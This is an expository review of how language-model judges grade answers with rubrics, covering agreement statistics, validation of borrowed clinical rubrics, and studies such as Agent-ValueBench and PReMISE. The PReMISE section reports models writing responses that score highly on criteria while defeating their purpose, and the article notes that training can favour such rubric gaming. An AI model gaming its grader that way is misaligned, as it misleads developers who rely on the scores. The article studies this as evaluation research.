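# Validated rubrics for language-model judges: reproducibility, auditability and accuracy

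## What rubric-based grading by language models is, and how agreement is measured

In rubric-based grading by language models, a model scores written answers using a rubric, which is a written standard for what earns each score. The answers usually come from another language model, and might include a chatbot's reply to someone with chest pain or a draft legal memo. Researchers call the grading model an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use its scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Teachers used rubrics long before language models existed, so that two people marking the same essay would look for the same things.

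A rubric is meant to make a judge's grading more reliable. How well it does so depends partly on where the rubric came from and whether anyone has tested it, and partly on whether "reliable" means reproducible, auditable or accurate. A judge can give the same wrong score every time, and every score in a grading record can be wrong even if the record is open to inspection.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

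A program can grade some answers by checking a sum against an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Open-ended answers have no key. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score them by counting the words they share with a reference text, but two good summaries of the same article may share hardly any wording. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared such metrics with human ratings of news summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts single words in common, had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. GPT-4, working from written criteria, reached 0.51.

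Human grading can be expensive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, collected about 3,000 judgments from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued the lawyers' time at roughly $48,500.

In the simplest setup, an LLM judge receives a task with either one answer to rate, for example from 1 to 10, or two answers from which to pick the better. It returns text, usually a short rationale with a score or verdict that software then extracts. A rubric adds scoring criteria to the input. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open judge model whose input has four parts: the instruction, the response to grade, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The model writes feedback, then a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

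Without guidance of this kind, judges respond to things that have little to do with quality, the best known being the order in which answers are presented. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed pairs of answers in both orders to judges from four older open-weight model families, and the verdict changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Newer models mostly do better, though unevenly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, but it used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 12.5 points in the test by Norman and colleagues,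 which used real pairs, so a low bias figure may be partly due to an easy test.

Judges differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. When Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter by 12. Formatting had a larger effect, with four of the five judges favouring markdown versions over plain prose with the same content by 40 to 76 points. Two human annotators who judged a sample of those pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

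Judges also favour answers from their own model family. Because a judge may support these answers simply because they are better, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge, testing, for example, whether Qwen answers got more support from a Qwen judge than from the others. Answers from all four families got more support from their own family's judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A simpler comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the rest, had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. With the answers held fixed, both showed a lift of 7.6 points.

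A rubric does not remove a judge's preference for its own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that even with criteria a program can verify, such as "no commas", most judges passed their own failing outputs more readily than those of unrelated models. With subjective medical criteria, the effect shifted model scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference in medical evaluation.

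### The parts of a rubric

A rubric consists of criteria, each describing one thing to look for, such as "advises calling emergency services". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, distinguishes three forms of criteria. A binary criterion is either met or unmet. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, ideally with a description of an answer at each level. A nominal criterion sorts answers into unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long".

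Criteria usually have weights, some of them negative to penalize things an answer should not contain. In an invented rubric for a reply to someone with chest pain, "advises calling emergency services" is worth 5 points, "asks how long the pain has lasted" 2, "uses plain language" 1 and "suggests driving to hospital alone" −4. A reply in plain language that advises calling emergency services but suggests driving alone as an alternative gets 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the total of the positive weights, here 8, and limit the result to between 0 and 1, so the reply scores 0.25. Without the penalty it would have scored 0.75. Choosing the size of that penalty takes considerable medical judgment, but the judge can grade the reply without knowing it. Pombal and colleagues note that in HealthBench, a large medical benchmark, the judge assesses each criterion without seeing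 its weight.

The last part, which many rubrics lack, is a reference answer. The judge can compare the response with this answer instead of having to solve the problem itself. The value of the comparison depends on the reference answer being correct.

In educational measurement, strictly speaking, a rubric needs descriptions of performance levels, and a list of yes/no items is a checklist. People who evaluate language models call both rubrics.

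Rubrics also differ in how the score comes about. Holistic scoring gives one overall mark with all the criteria in mind. Analytic scoring gives each criterion its own mark and combines the marks afterwards. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, add an "atomic" kind, in which every criterion shrinks to a single yes/no proposition. The main argument for separate scores is the halo effect: a rater who likes an essay tends to mark it up on everything, spelling included. Separate scores also let a developer see which criteria the judge handles badly. (How a judge works through criteria one at a time, and whether its scores really follow them, is a matter of its own.)

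The argument against rubrics is that quality may not divide neatly into separate criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that a rubric limits attention to what its author thought of in advance, and that experienced professionals often recognise merits in a piece of work that they would struggle to list.

Pairwise comparison asks only which of two answers is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they put an absolute value on one, and much later work on essay marking supports the idea. But a preference does not show whether either answer is good enough to use, and once thousands of preferences have gone into a ranking, it is hard to trace why a model ranks where it does. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers, was significantly stronger in pairwise comparison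 than in rubric-based scoring or direct rating on a numeric scale, perhaps because a judge's own answer is easier to recognise next to another model's. Pairwise comparison can be combined with a rubric. One of the prompts that Soumik tested had the judge score both answers on five criteria and then name a winner.

Rubrics and comparative judgment come from decades of research in educational and psychological measurement, but their use with language models is recent. In 2023 Liu and colleagues put a definition of each quality, such as coherence, into GPT-4's prompt and had the model write its own evaluation steps. Later that year, in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2024, Kim and colleagues moved from a few general qualities to custom standards. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000 and trained their judge on the result. Experts wrote the rubrics for several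 later benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench (2025), covering 5,000 medical conversations. *Rubricon* (2026) draws on further benchmarks with expert-written rubrics in law, finance, consulting and physics, and on one for everyday tasks such as shopping and home repair. Language models still help write some rubrics. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, finance experts drafted the rubrics, GPT-5.4 refined them, and at least three more experts reviewed each result.

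### Repeatable, auditable, correct

People who recommend rubrics tend to make three claims at once: that scores stay the same when the judge is rerun or replaced with another, that outsiders can audit the scores because each has a documented basis, and that the scores are correct. People routinely treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others, but they shouldn't.

Auditability is easy to confuse with the validity of the judgments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) assesses the two separately. For auditability, it looks at whether software could parse the judge's output, what happened when it could not, and what the intermediate verdicts were. A score can be bad even when all of these are satisfactory. Rao and Callison-Burch require a written reason with every verdict, but warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact. An auditor can check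 whether a quoted passage is in the answer, but it is much harder to establish whether the stated reason produced the score.

The other two claims correspond to reliability and validity, an old distinction in measurement. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the run, the judge or the wording of the prompt. Validity is how far scores measure the quality they are said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error lowers reliability by scattering repeated measurements, while systematic error threatens validity by pushing them all in the same direction.

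The US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) discusses, go further and define validity in terms of how a score is used. Evidence and theory must support a particular interpretation of the score for a particular purpose. On that view, "is this rubric valid?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out the purpose. Scores might be good enough to rank ten chatbots on average and still be useless for deciding whether one reply is safe to send to a patient.

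Reliability therefore cannot establish validity. If a judge adds a point to every answer that contains a bulleted list, its scores can still repeat perfectly. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and measured test-retest reliability for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the 16 (0.992) but the worst position bias of all 21, so its consistent verdicts partly reflected the order of the answers.

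*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts, some changing only the tone and others the substance, and measured how the verdicts of seven judges changed. Stability under changes of tone was 0.945, but responsiveness to changes of substance was only 0.319. The verdicts tended to change when a claim was broadened, but mostly did not when the same claim was stated with more certainty. A test that measured only the stability of scores would have rated these judges highly.

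Validity depends at least partly on reliability. If the score for one answer is mostly noise, it can't be a valid basis for a decision about that answer, although an average over many noisy scores may still be informative.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-judge agreement measures how often LLM judges agree with one another, and it bears on reliability. Expert agreement compares a judge with qualified people and is the usual evidence for validity. This evidence is imperfect because experts and judges can respond to the same surface cues, and the experts may not agree among themselves. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two graduate-level researchers gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs.

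The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the percentage of matching verdicts. Its weakness is that two raters who pay no attention to the answers will still match fairly often, especially when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

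Suppose a physician and an LLM judge each grade the same 100 answers on one criterion. Each marks the criterion as met in 80 answers. They agree that it is met in 70 and unmet in 10.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Physician: unmet** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 80%. By chance alone, the judge and the physician would both say "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "unmet" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, a bit more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that the judge caught half of the 20 answers that the physician marked "unmet". A judge that marked every answer "met" would also agree with the physician 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

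Kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels. If both raters had marked 50 of the 100 answers as met and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. If each rater had instead marked 95 as met and they had never agreed on a failure, raw agreement would have been 90%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. This is the situation to worry about for a safety criterion that most answers satisfy.

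Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues report 66.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o, and 95.6% and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their most striking gaps, 34 to 41 points, are on the older benchmark MT-Bench. Part of the gap there arises because the percentages leave out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa counts ties as a third label.

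Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of raters and several kinds of scale. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Liu and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.07 among people who compared summaries by professional writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, which is so low that there is almost no human standard for a judge to match.

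On a scale from 1 to 5, mistaking a 4 for a 5 is less serious than mistaking a 1 for a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) therefore weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of four levels counts sixteen times as much as an error of one. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on four ordinal criteria, it chose the exact level in only 38 to 58% of cases but was within one level in 85 to 93%. QWK for the naturalness of the conversation was 0.719. Whether this agreement is good enough depends on whether a one-level error matters for the decision being made.

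Many papers instead report correlations, which don't measure agreement. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them. In the same experiment, the judge's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores and were on average 0.17 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. That bias may be harmless when the scores are used to rank systems, but with a fixed pass mark it would pass answers that should fail.

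The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality between answers rather than error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a closely related coefficient, on which 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects true quality and 30% is measurement error. By convention, anything above 0.7 is acceptable. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count a constant gap between raters as error, so a reported value means little unless the version is named. A judge's ICC will also fall when the answers are nearly equal in quality, even if the judge makes no more errors, because there is less real difference to detect.

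## What makes a rubric validated, and borrowing one from outside

Validity depends on what people use a score for, so a rubric is validated only for particular uses. Calling it validated means there is an argument that a certain kind of rater, using the rubric on a certain kind of material, produces scores good enough for a certain decision. To support that argument, specialists in educational and psychological measurement look for evidence that the criteria cover the quality in question (the "construct") without including anything irrelevant, that raters use the criteria as intended, that the items relate to one another as parts of the same quality should, and that the scores relate sensibly to measures from outside the rubric. The psychologist Samuel Messick set out an influential version of this scheme.

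### The evidence for one criterion

PDSQI-9 is a nine-item rubric for the summaries that language models write from patients' medical notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a team centred on the University of Wisconsin built it using Messick's validity framework and had seven physicians complete 779 evaluations of 200 summaries with it. One of its criteria, "succinct", gives a summary 1 to 5 points for being brief, to the point and free of redundancy. Some of the evidence for this criterion is much stronger than the rest.

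The evidence on content comes from a panel of nine people, including three physicians, two software developers and two data scientists. They started from PDQI-9, an older instrument for notes written by doctors, dropped two of its items and added others for problems typical of language models. They refined the definitions over three rounds, and then the panel's three physicians, all senior, tried the instrument out until they agreed on the wording. This supports including brevity in a measure of summary quality. However, the same three physicians later trained the raters, so nobody outside the panel had checked the definition of brevity by then.

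The evidence on whether the physician raters used the criterion as intended is mostly indirect. They attended a live training session with three worked cases, practised on three more and then scored independently. For "succinct", their ICC was 0.911 and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.663. The ICC is much higher partly because this version describes the group's average score and ignores constant gaps between strict and lenient raters, while alpha reflects every individual disagreement. Neither number distinguishes judgments of redundancy from judgments of length.

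To see whether the items are related, the team ran a factor analysis, which groups criteria whose scores rise and fall together. "Succinct" fell into a group with "organized", "cited" and "useful". Its loading of 0.647 means that the common factor accounts for about 42% of the variation in its scores (0.647 squared). A well-organised summary would plausibly also tend to be short, but a halo effect could produce much the same pattern.

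The outside measure was the length of the original notes. Longer notes should be harder to summarise briefly, and their summaries did score lower for "succinct", but the correlation was only −0.20, which leaves about 96% of the variation unexplained. The full instrument also separated the best summaries from the worst, though this was a fairly easy test because the worst came from weaker models prompted to make mistakes.

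So the case for "succinct" is decent but not overwhelming, and the case for other items is weaker. Anyone who borrows the instrument also gets "comprehensible", which had an ICC of 0.50 and an alpha of 0.146, probably because nearly all the summaries were readable.

### Where outside rubrics come from

The main reason to borrow a rubric is independence. A team that writes its own criteria can unintentionally favour its own model's strengths, whereas the criteria in a borrowed rubric were chosen by other people for other reasons. A borrowed rubric may also come with validation evidence that would take months to collect again.

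One source is an examining body's official examination key, which has authority and usually gives a reference answer as well as the marks for each part. A Taiwanese examination study, discussed later under accuracy, belongs in this category. But such a key is meant for trained examiners who know which unexpected answers deserve credit, and that knowledge may not be written down.

Rubrics can also come from practitioners, as HealthBench's physician-written criteria do. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a smaller example. Physicians sorted real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system into four categories, and an LLM judge applied the same scheme. The judge matched the physicians' reference in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852, and was not systematically more lenient or stricter than they were. Sorting into a few well-defined categories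 is probably easier to delegate to a model than grading on a five-point scale.

The third source is instruments that had a record of use by human raters before any model applied them. PDSQI-9 is one, and the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, is a much more widely used one. Medical reviewers use RoB 2 to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. It has 22 questions in five domains, and a trained reviewer needs at least half an hour per trial.

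Researchers who borrow a rubric often change it. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* had students use PDQI-9 to rate summaries of recorded consultations, but removed two of its nine questions because the students could not answer them in that setting. The researchers also translated the other seven into Dutch, and one clinician reviewed the translation. These changes were sensible, but the published evidence concerns the nine questions in English, and how much of it carries over to the seven in Dutch is a judgment call.

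### The transfer problem

Replacing the human raters with a language model is a bigger change than translating the instrument. Validating an instrument with physicians does not validate it with a model as the rater, because much of the evidence was about the physicians. The content evidence mostly still applies, since if brevity mattered in a clinical summary before, it still does. But it takes new evidence to show that the model uses "succinct" as intended. The structure of the scores may also change, because a model can have halo effects of its own, and so may the scores' relation to outside measures.

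Models can misapply RoB 2. *ROBoto2* (2025) compared four models with 245 manual assessments and found the models overly conservative. They often chose "high risk" or "no information" even when the trial report contained the evidence. The strongest models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the size of the gap is out of date. The type of error is still relevant, because the models were given the reviewers' questions but apparently didn't apply the reviewers' standard for how much evidence is enough.

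Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested whether PDSQI-9 transfers from physicians to language-model judges. They used 160 of the 200 physician-scored summaries to develop the judges and kept 40 for the test. Like the physicians, each judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor it was for and the instrument. They compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of the judge. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five scored examples in its prompt, reached an ICC of 0.818. Replacing one of the physicians with this judge did not significantly change the panel's reliability. An evaluation cost about five cents and took 22 seconds, compared with roughly ten minutes for a physician.

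This is good evidence that the transfer can work, with some reservations. The ICC is again the version that ignores a constant gap between raters, and o3-mini typically gave either the same score as the physicians or one point more, which would be a problem wherever summaries had to reach a minimum score. The result is also specific to this judge. With the same rubric, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332, and 0.560 after extra training on the physicians' scores. In one example, the physicians' median score for "synthesized" was 2. o3-mini also gave 2, but GPT-4o gave 5 and praised the summary for grouping its themes well. Every judge was given the rubric, so the study cannot show how much of the agreement was due to it. The summaries came from a single health system, though a second test, on 31 summaries from another source with a different rubric, gave an ICC of 0.710.

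The more recent *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this kind of result more clearly. It compared six open-weight judges with expert panels on texts from a German university hospital. Several of its criteria share names with those in PDSQI-9, though the wording may differ. To estimate the effect of replacing the experts on tasks scored one text at a time, the study used a judge that had aligned well with them. The judge's rating differed from the panel's in 57.2% of cases. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because an individual expert would also differ from the panel fairly often. But on summaries of clinical reports, every judge's average error was significantly larger than the human benchmark.

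"Succinct" was the worst criterion there, with the chosen judge overrating the reports by an average of 1.31 points on a five-point scale. But on summaries of nursing records, all the judges' errors on "succinct" were within the human range. The same judges and criterion gave quite different results on two kinds of document from one hospital, which is a strong reason to repeat the validation locally.

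Pakull and colleagues also tried describing each criterion in more detail, but this increased the error of all six models on these tasks. Adding examples of scored texts worked better and significantly reduced the error of three models. The researchers' explanation, which is a guess, is that detailed rules override the meaning a model already attaches to a word like "succinct", while examples refine it. Even if that is wrong, the results are a reason not to assume that wording which helps human raters will also help a model.

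A single correction won't fix every criterion either, because the judge that overrated "succinct" and "accurate" underrated "thorough". In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, models reproduced clinicians' ratings well overall but did worse on the section about changes to medication, possibly in part because the twenty-odd clinicians had applied the standard unevenly. An average across criteria would hide this weakness, which is especially serious in a section about medication.

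### How Agent-ValueBench tested its judge

Some AI safety evaluations also use expert-reviewed rubrics. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures which values AI agents act on when two values conflict. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task with software tools. Each of the benchmark's 4,335 tasks has a rubric listing behaviours that would express one value or the other. The judge scores each behaviour 0, 1 or 2, using a description of what the agent must do to earn each score.

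A language model drafted the rubrics from a template that the researchers had designed by hand. Psychologists then proofread every rubric, repairing 327 and rewriting 46. Psychologists also rated a sample of 60 finished rubrics on coverage, relevance, clarity, grounding in observable evidence and redundancy. The content validity index, the share of favourable ratings, was 0.982. This is a bit generous because it counts a rating of 3 out of 4, "adequate, minor revision required", as favourable. Counting only the top rating, "usable as-is", gives 0.874.

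Dong and colleagues then separately tested how well the judge applied the rubrics. Three psychologists independently scored 100 trajectories with the final rubrics, without knowing which model had produced each trajectory or how the judge had scored it. The psychologists agreed well with one another, with an ICC of 0.84 to 0.86 for their average scores. The judge's scores for each value had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 with the panel's. Across 1,080 individual rubric items, the judge gave exactly the human score 91.8% of the time, and its average error of 0.09 points implies that it was rarely off by more than one level.

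The 91.8% is raw agreement, so some of it is due to chance. The judge's most common error was to give 2 where the psychologists gave 1 for partial success. If the judge over-credits both values in a task equally, the comparison between them still holds, and judge and panel did agree in 92 of 100 cases on which value the agent had favoured, or that it was a near-tie. Over-crediting is a bigger problem for claims about how strongly an agent adheres to a single value, because it raises all of those scores.

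The blind test also could not show whether the rubric itself was sound. The psychologists had to apply it exactly as written, so their agreement with the judge shows that the judge applies the rubric roughly as they do, but a flaw in the rubric would have misled both. A further check helps address this. People assessed 300 agent runs as a whole, and their view of which value had prevailed matched the rubric's result in 274 of them (91.3%).

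### PReMISE: testing the rubric and the judge as a unit

If validity has to be established for each pairing of rubric and judge, it makes sense to test the pairing directly. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) does this for general-purpose rubrics, which apply to many different prompts. It treats a judge with two different rubrics as two different measuring instruments. The paper compares rubrics from six sources, including its own method, which derives criteria from pairs of answers where one was preferred to the other. It puts each rubric through four kinds of test.

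In the test of structure, three language models voted on five yes/no questions about each criterion: whether it measures only one thing, is free of contradictions, can be assessed from the prompt and the response, is concrete enough to apply, and is clear about when it applies. The average criterion passed between 2.1 and 4.5 of the five, depending on the source of the rubric. The test helps catch badly written criteria, but it is much less thorough than the content review that PDSQI-9 or Agent-ValueBench went through, because no expert considers whether something important is missing.

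Roy and colleagues measured reliability by checking whether three different judges agree, whether one judge gives the same verdict when rerun, and whether its scores change when the criterion is paraphrased. The rubric from a method called Auto-Rubric was the most stable when rerun, with verdicts changing in 13.9% of pairs, but it had the lowest agreement between judges, with an alpha of 0.32. A paper that reported only one of these numbers could make the same rubric look excellent or poor.

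The test that matters most for this subject is whether the rubric makes the judge more accurate than it would be without one. Accuracy here means picking the preferred answer of a pair. Roy and colleagues' headline result is a rise from 65.0% to 68.6%, but that compares two versions of their own rubric. They had built the first version from criteria that often distinguished the two answers in a pair, regardless of which answer people liked better. (Length is a typical example: it separates many pairs, but the longer answer wins only about half the time.) For the second version they kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. The comparison with no rubric at all is less flattering:

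| Judge | No rubric | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

These are averages over four datasets, and the judge read the whole rubric before giving a single verdict. The first version made all three judges worse, even though its criteria had passed an average of 4.2 of the five structural checks. The second version raised one judge's score by 0.8 points and another's by 0.2, but lowered the smallest judge's by 0.6. Each single-dataset figure has a margin of error of one to two points, so these differences are hard to distinguish from zero. The rubrics from other sources did about as well.

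Most of the accuracy lost with the first version was on UltraFeedback, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from 82.0% to 73.4%. On the other three datasets, it stayed within 1.5 points of its accuracy without a rubric. UltraFeedback's preference labels came from an AI model, not people, so it is a questionable outside measure. More generally, agreement with preferences is a limited test of a rubric. If people prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it, a rubric that makes the judge catch the mistake will lower the judge's measured accuracy.

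The last test is whether the rubric resists exploitation. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and another model check which of the high-scoring responses did defeat it. With the first version of their rubric, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Rewording the criteria cut this to 36.0% and barely changed the accuracy or the agreement between judges (alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519). The exact rates are uncertain because, when people reviewed a small sample, they found that 6 of the 22 responses flagged by the checking model were not exploits.

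Precise criteria were often easier to exploit than vague ones, since they give an attacker a clear target. This partly conflicts with the usual advice to make every criterion concrete and observable. Precision is probably still worth it for scoring a fixed set of answers written before the rubric existed. It is less clearly worth it when developers train a model on the rubric's scores, because training will favour any response that scores well, including those that miss the point.

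## Who writes the criteria and who may change them

A rubric normally takes several rounds to write. Someone drafts the criteria, tries them on real outputs, and revises them when some prove to be missing, wrong or ambiguous. Eventually the team freezes the rubric, ideally with a version number and a hash that would reveal later edits, so that every output is judged against the same criteria.

Who writes the rubric matters a lot, even among people with similar expertise. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Google had three engineers each write a rubric for the same five software bugs and then judge 52 patches (proposed code fixes). Their verdicts had a Fleiss's kappa (a kappa for three or more raters) of only 0.31. When the engineers judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, they agreed with their own earlier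 verdicts at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Two engineers using the same rubric agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.84. Five bugs is a small sample, but much of the disagreement between raters seems to have come from differences in their rubrics.

Some teams have humans write all the criteria. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI agents that research a question online and write a long report. One expert drafts each prompt and its criteria, a second comments until both are satisfied, and a third independently does a final review. The experts have strong technical backgrounds and work in familiar areas, but they aren't necessarily specialists in each topic. The benchmark's 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work. The team avoided model-written drafts because people who review a draft tend to anchor on it.

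### Criteria drift

Even careful people change their minds about their criteria once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine industry practitioners using a tool called EvalGen. A language model in the tool suggests yes/no criteria, the user edits them and marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool picks the automated checks that best match those marks. The practitioners assessed a model's lists of the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets.

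The practitioners worked out their criteria by grading outputs, even though they needed criteria to grade. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them started by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included such items, they wanted to pass lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

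Fixing a rubric in advance assumes that its author already knows the standard. Shankar and colleagues question this assumption. They argue that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs, and they doubt that more time would help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in sessions of about an hour. The weaker claim, that a rubric written without looking at any outputs will probably miss something important, is hard to dispute.

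Adding a missing criterion usually improves a rubric. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" because the model keeps failing it is more worrying, since the standard depends on which model the author happened to look at. If a team adjusts its rubric to one model's habits and then uses it to compare that model with a rival, the comparison is unfair. A reasonable compromise is to let the criteria change during the trial, using outputs from several models, and to freeze them before scoring the outputs that count. Any later change should require regrading everything. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, the sort of error that regrading would remove.

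### Criteria drafted by language models

Language models can draft criteria far more cheaply than experts. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, used the GER-Eval framework to test whether models can both design and apply a rubric. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, read a task description, wrote criteria with definitions and scales, and used them to score dialogues, answers to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries.

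The models wrote five to eight criteria per task, and most corresponded to something in the human rubric, though the overlap was uneven for both kinds of summary. How consistently different models applied the criteria depended on the task. When they scored dialogues with Llama's criteria, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.73 and 0.81 for every criterion. On biomedical summaries it was below 0.2 for every criterion, whether Llama or GPT-4o had written the rubric.

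Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against having one model write a rubric and then using it with all other models. That conclusion seems too broad given the results on dialogues. It is also unclear whether a human author would have helped with the biomedical texts. Even with the human-written rubric, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of only 0.14 on biomedical summaries, compared with 0.81 on dialogues.

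Siro and colleagues also conclude that models understand their own criteria better than human ones, but their figures don't really support this. They measured how often a model gave the same score with and without worked examples in its prompt. Scores were more consistent with the human rubric in 14 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and with the model's own rubric in 5. The models are now old, so the study is more useful for its design than for its estimate of what models can do.

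Other evidence favours human authors. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models reproduced HealthBench's physician-written criteria poorly, although its similarity scores depend partly on shared wording. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy on the RubricBench benchmark by an average of 27%.

The usual compromise is for a model to draft the criteria and people to correct them. Shi and colleagues tested this on 50 bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each bug report and the engineers' actual fix, then drafted a rubric for judging other fixes. One developer edited the draft and recorded the reasons, and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, typically by 14% of the text.

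Most of the edits were deletions. In 31 rubrics the developers removed unnecessary requirements, such as keeping changes minimal, and in 10 they loosened criteria that fitted the known fix too closely. The drafts had treated one correct solution as the only one. Editing the rubrics raised the share of valid patches the judge accepted from 66% to 93%, and raised its kappa with the human consensus from 0.38 to 0.57. With no rubric and only the known fix to compare against, kappa was 0.39, about the same as with the unedited drafts. On the patches where the human raters had been unanimous from the start, editing raised kappa from 0.52 to 0.75.

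Some of this improvement came from the test's design. The human raters had also used the edited rubrics, so a judge working from the same text should agree with them more than one working from a draft. The developers added material to only 3 of the 50 rubrics, either because the drafts were already complete or because it is hard to notice what is missing from a draft that looks finished.

Models can also make human-written criteria worse by elaborating them. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of their rubrics: the plain expert-written criteria, the same criteria with a few short examples in brackets, and a version that a language model had rewritten with extra qualifiers and examples. They measured the judge's agreement with experts using macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that experts agreed with and the share of the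 experts' uses that the judge matched. Macro F1 averages these scores across the verdicts, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Verdicts allowed | Research agent graded | Plain criteria | Short examples added | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (met or not) | Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Two | Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Two | OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Three (with partial credit) | Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
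| Three | Gemini | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| Three | OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Adding examples improved performance slightly, by 1 to 4 points. Rewriting the criteria lowered performance by 15 to 22 points compared with the version that had examples. This fits the hospital study by Pakull and colleagues, in which scored examples improved judges' performance and longer descriptions reduced it. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge may have correctly applied a different standard.

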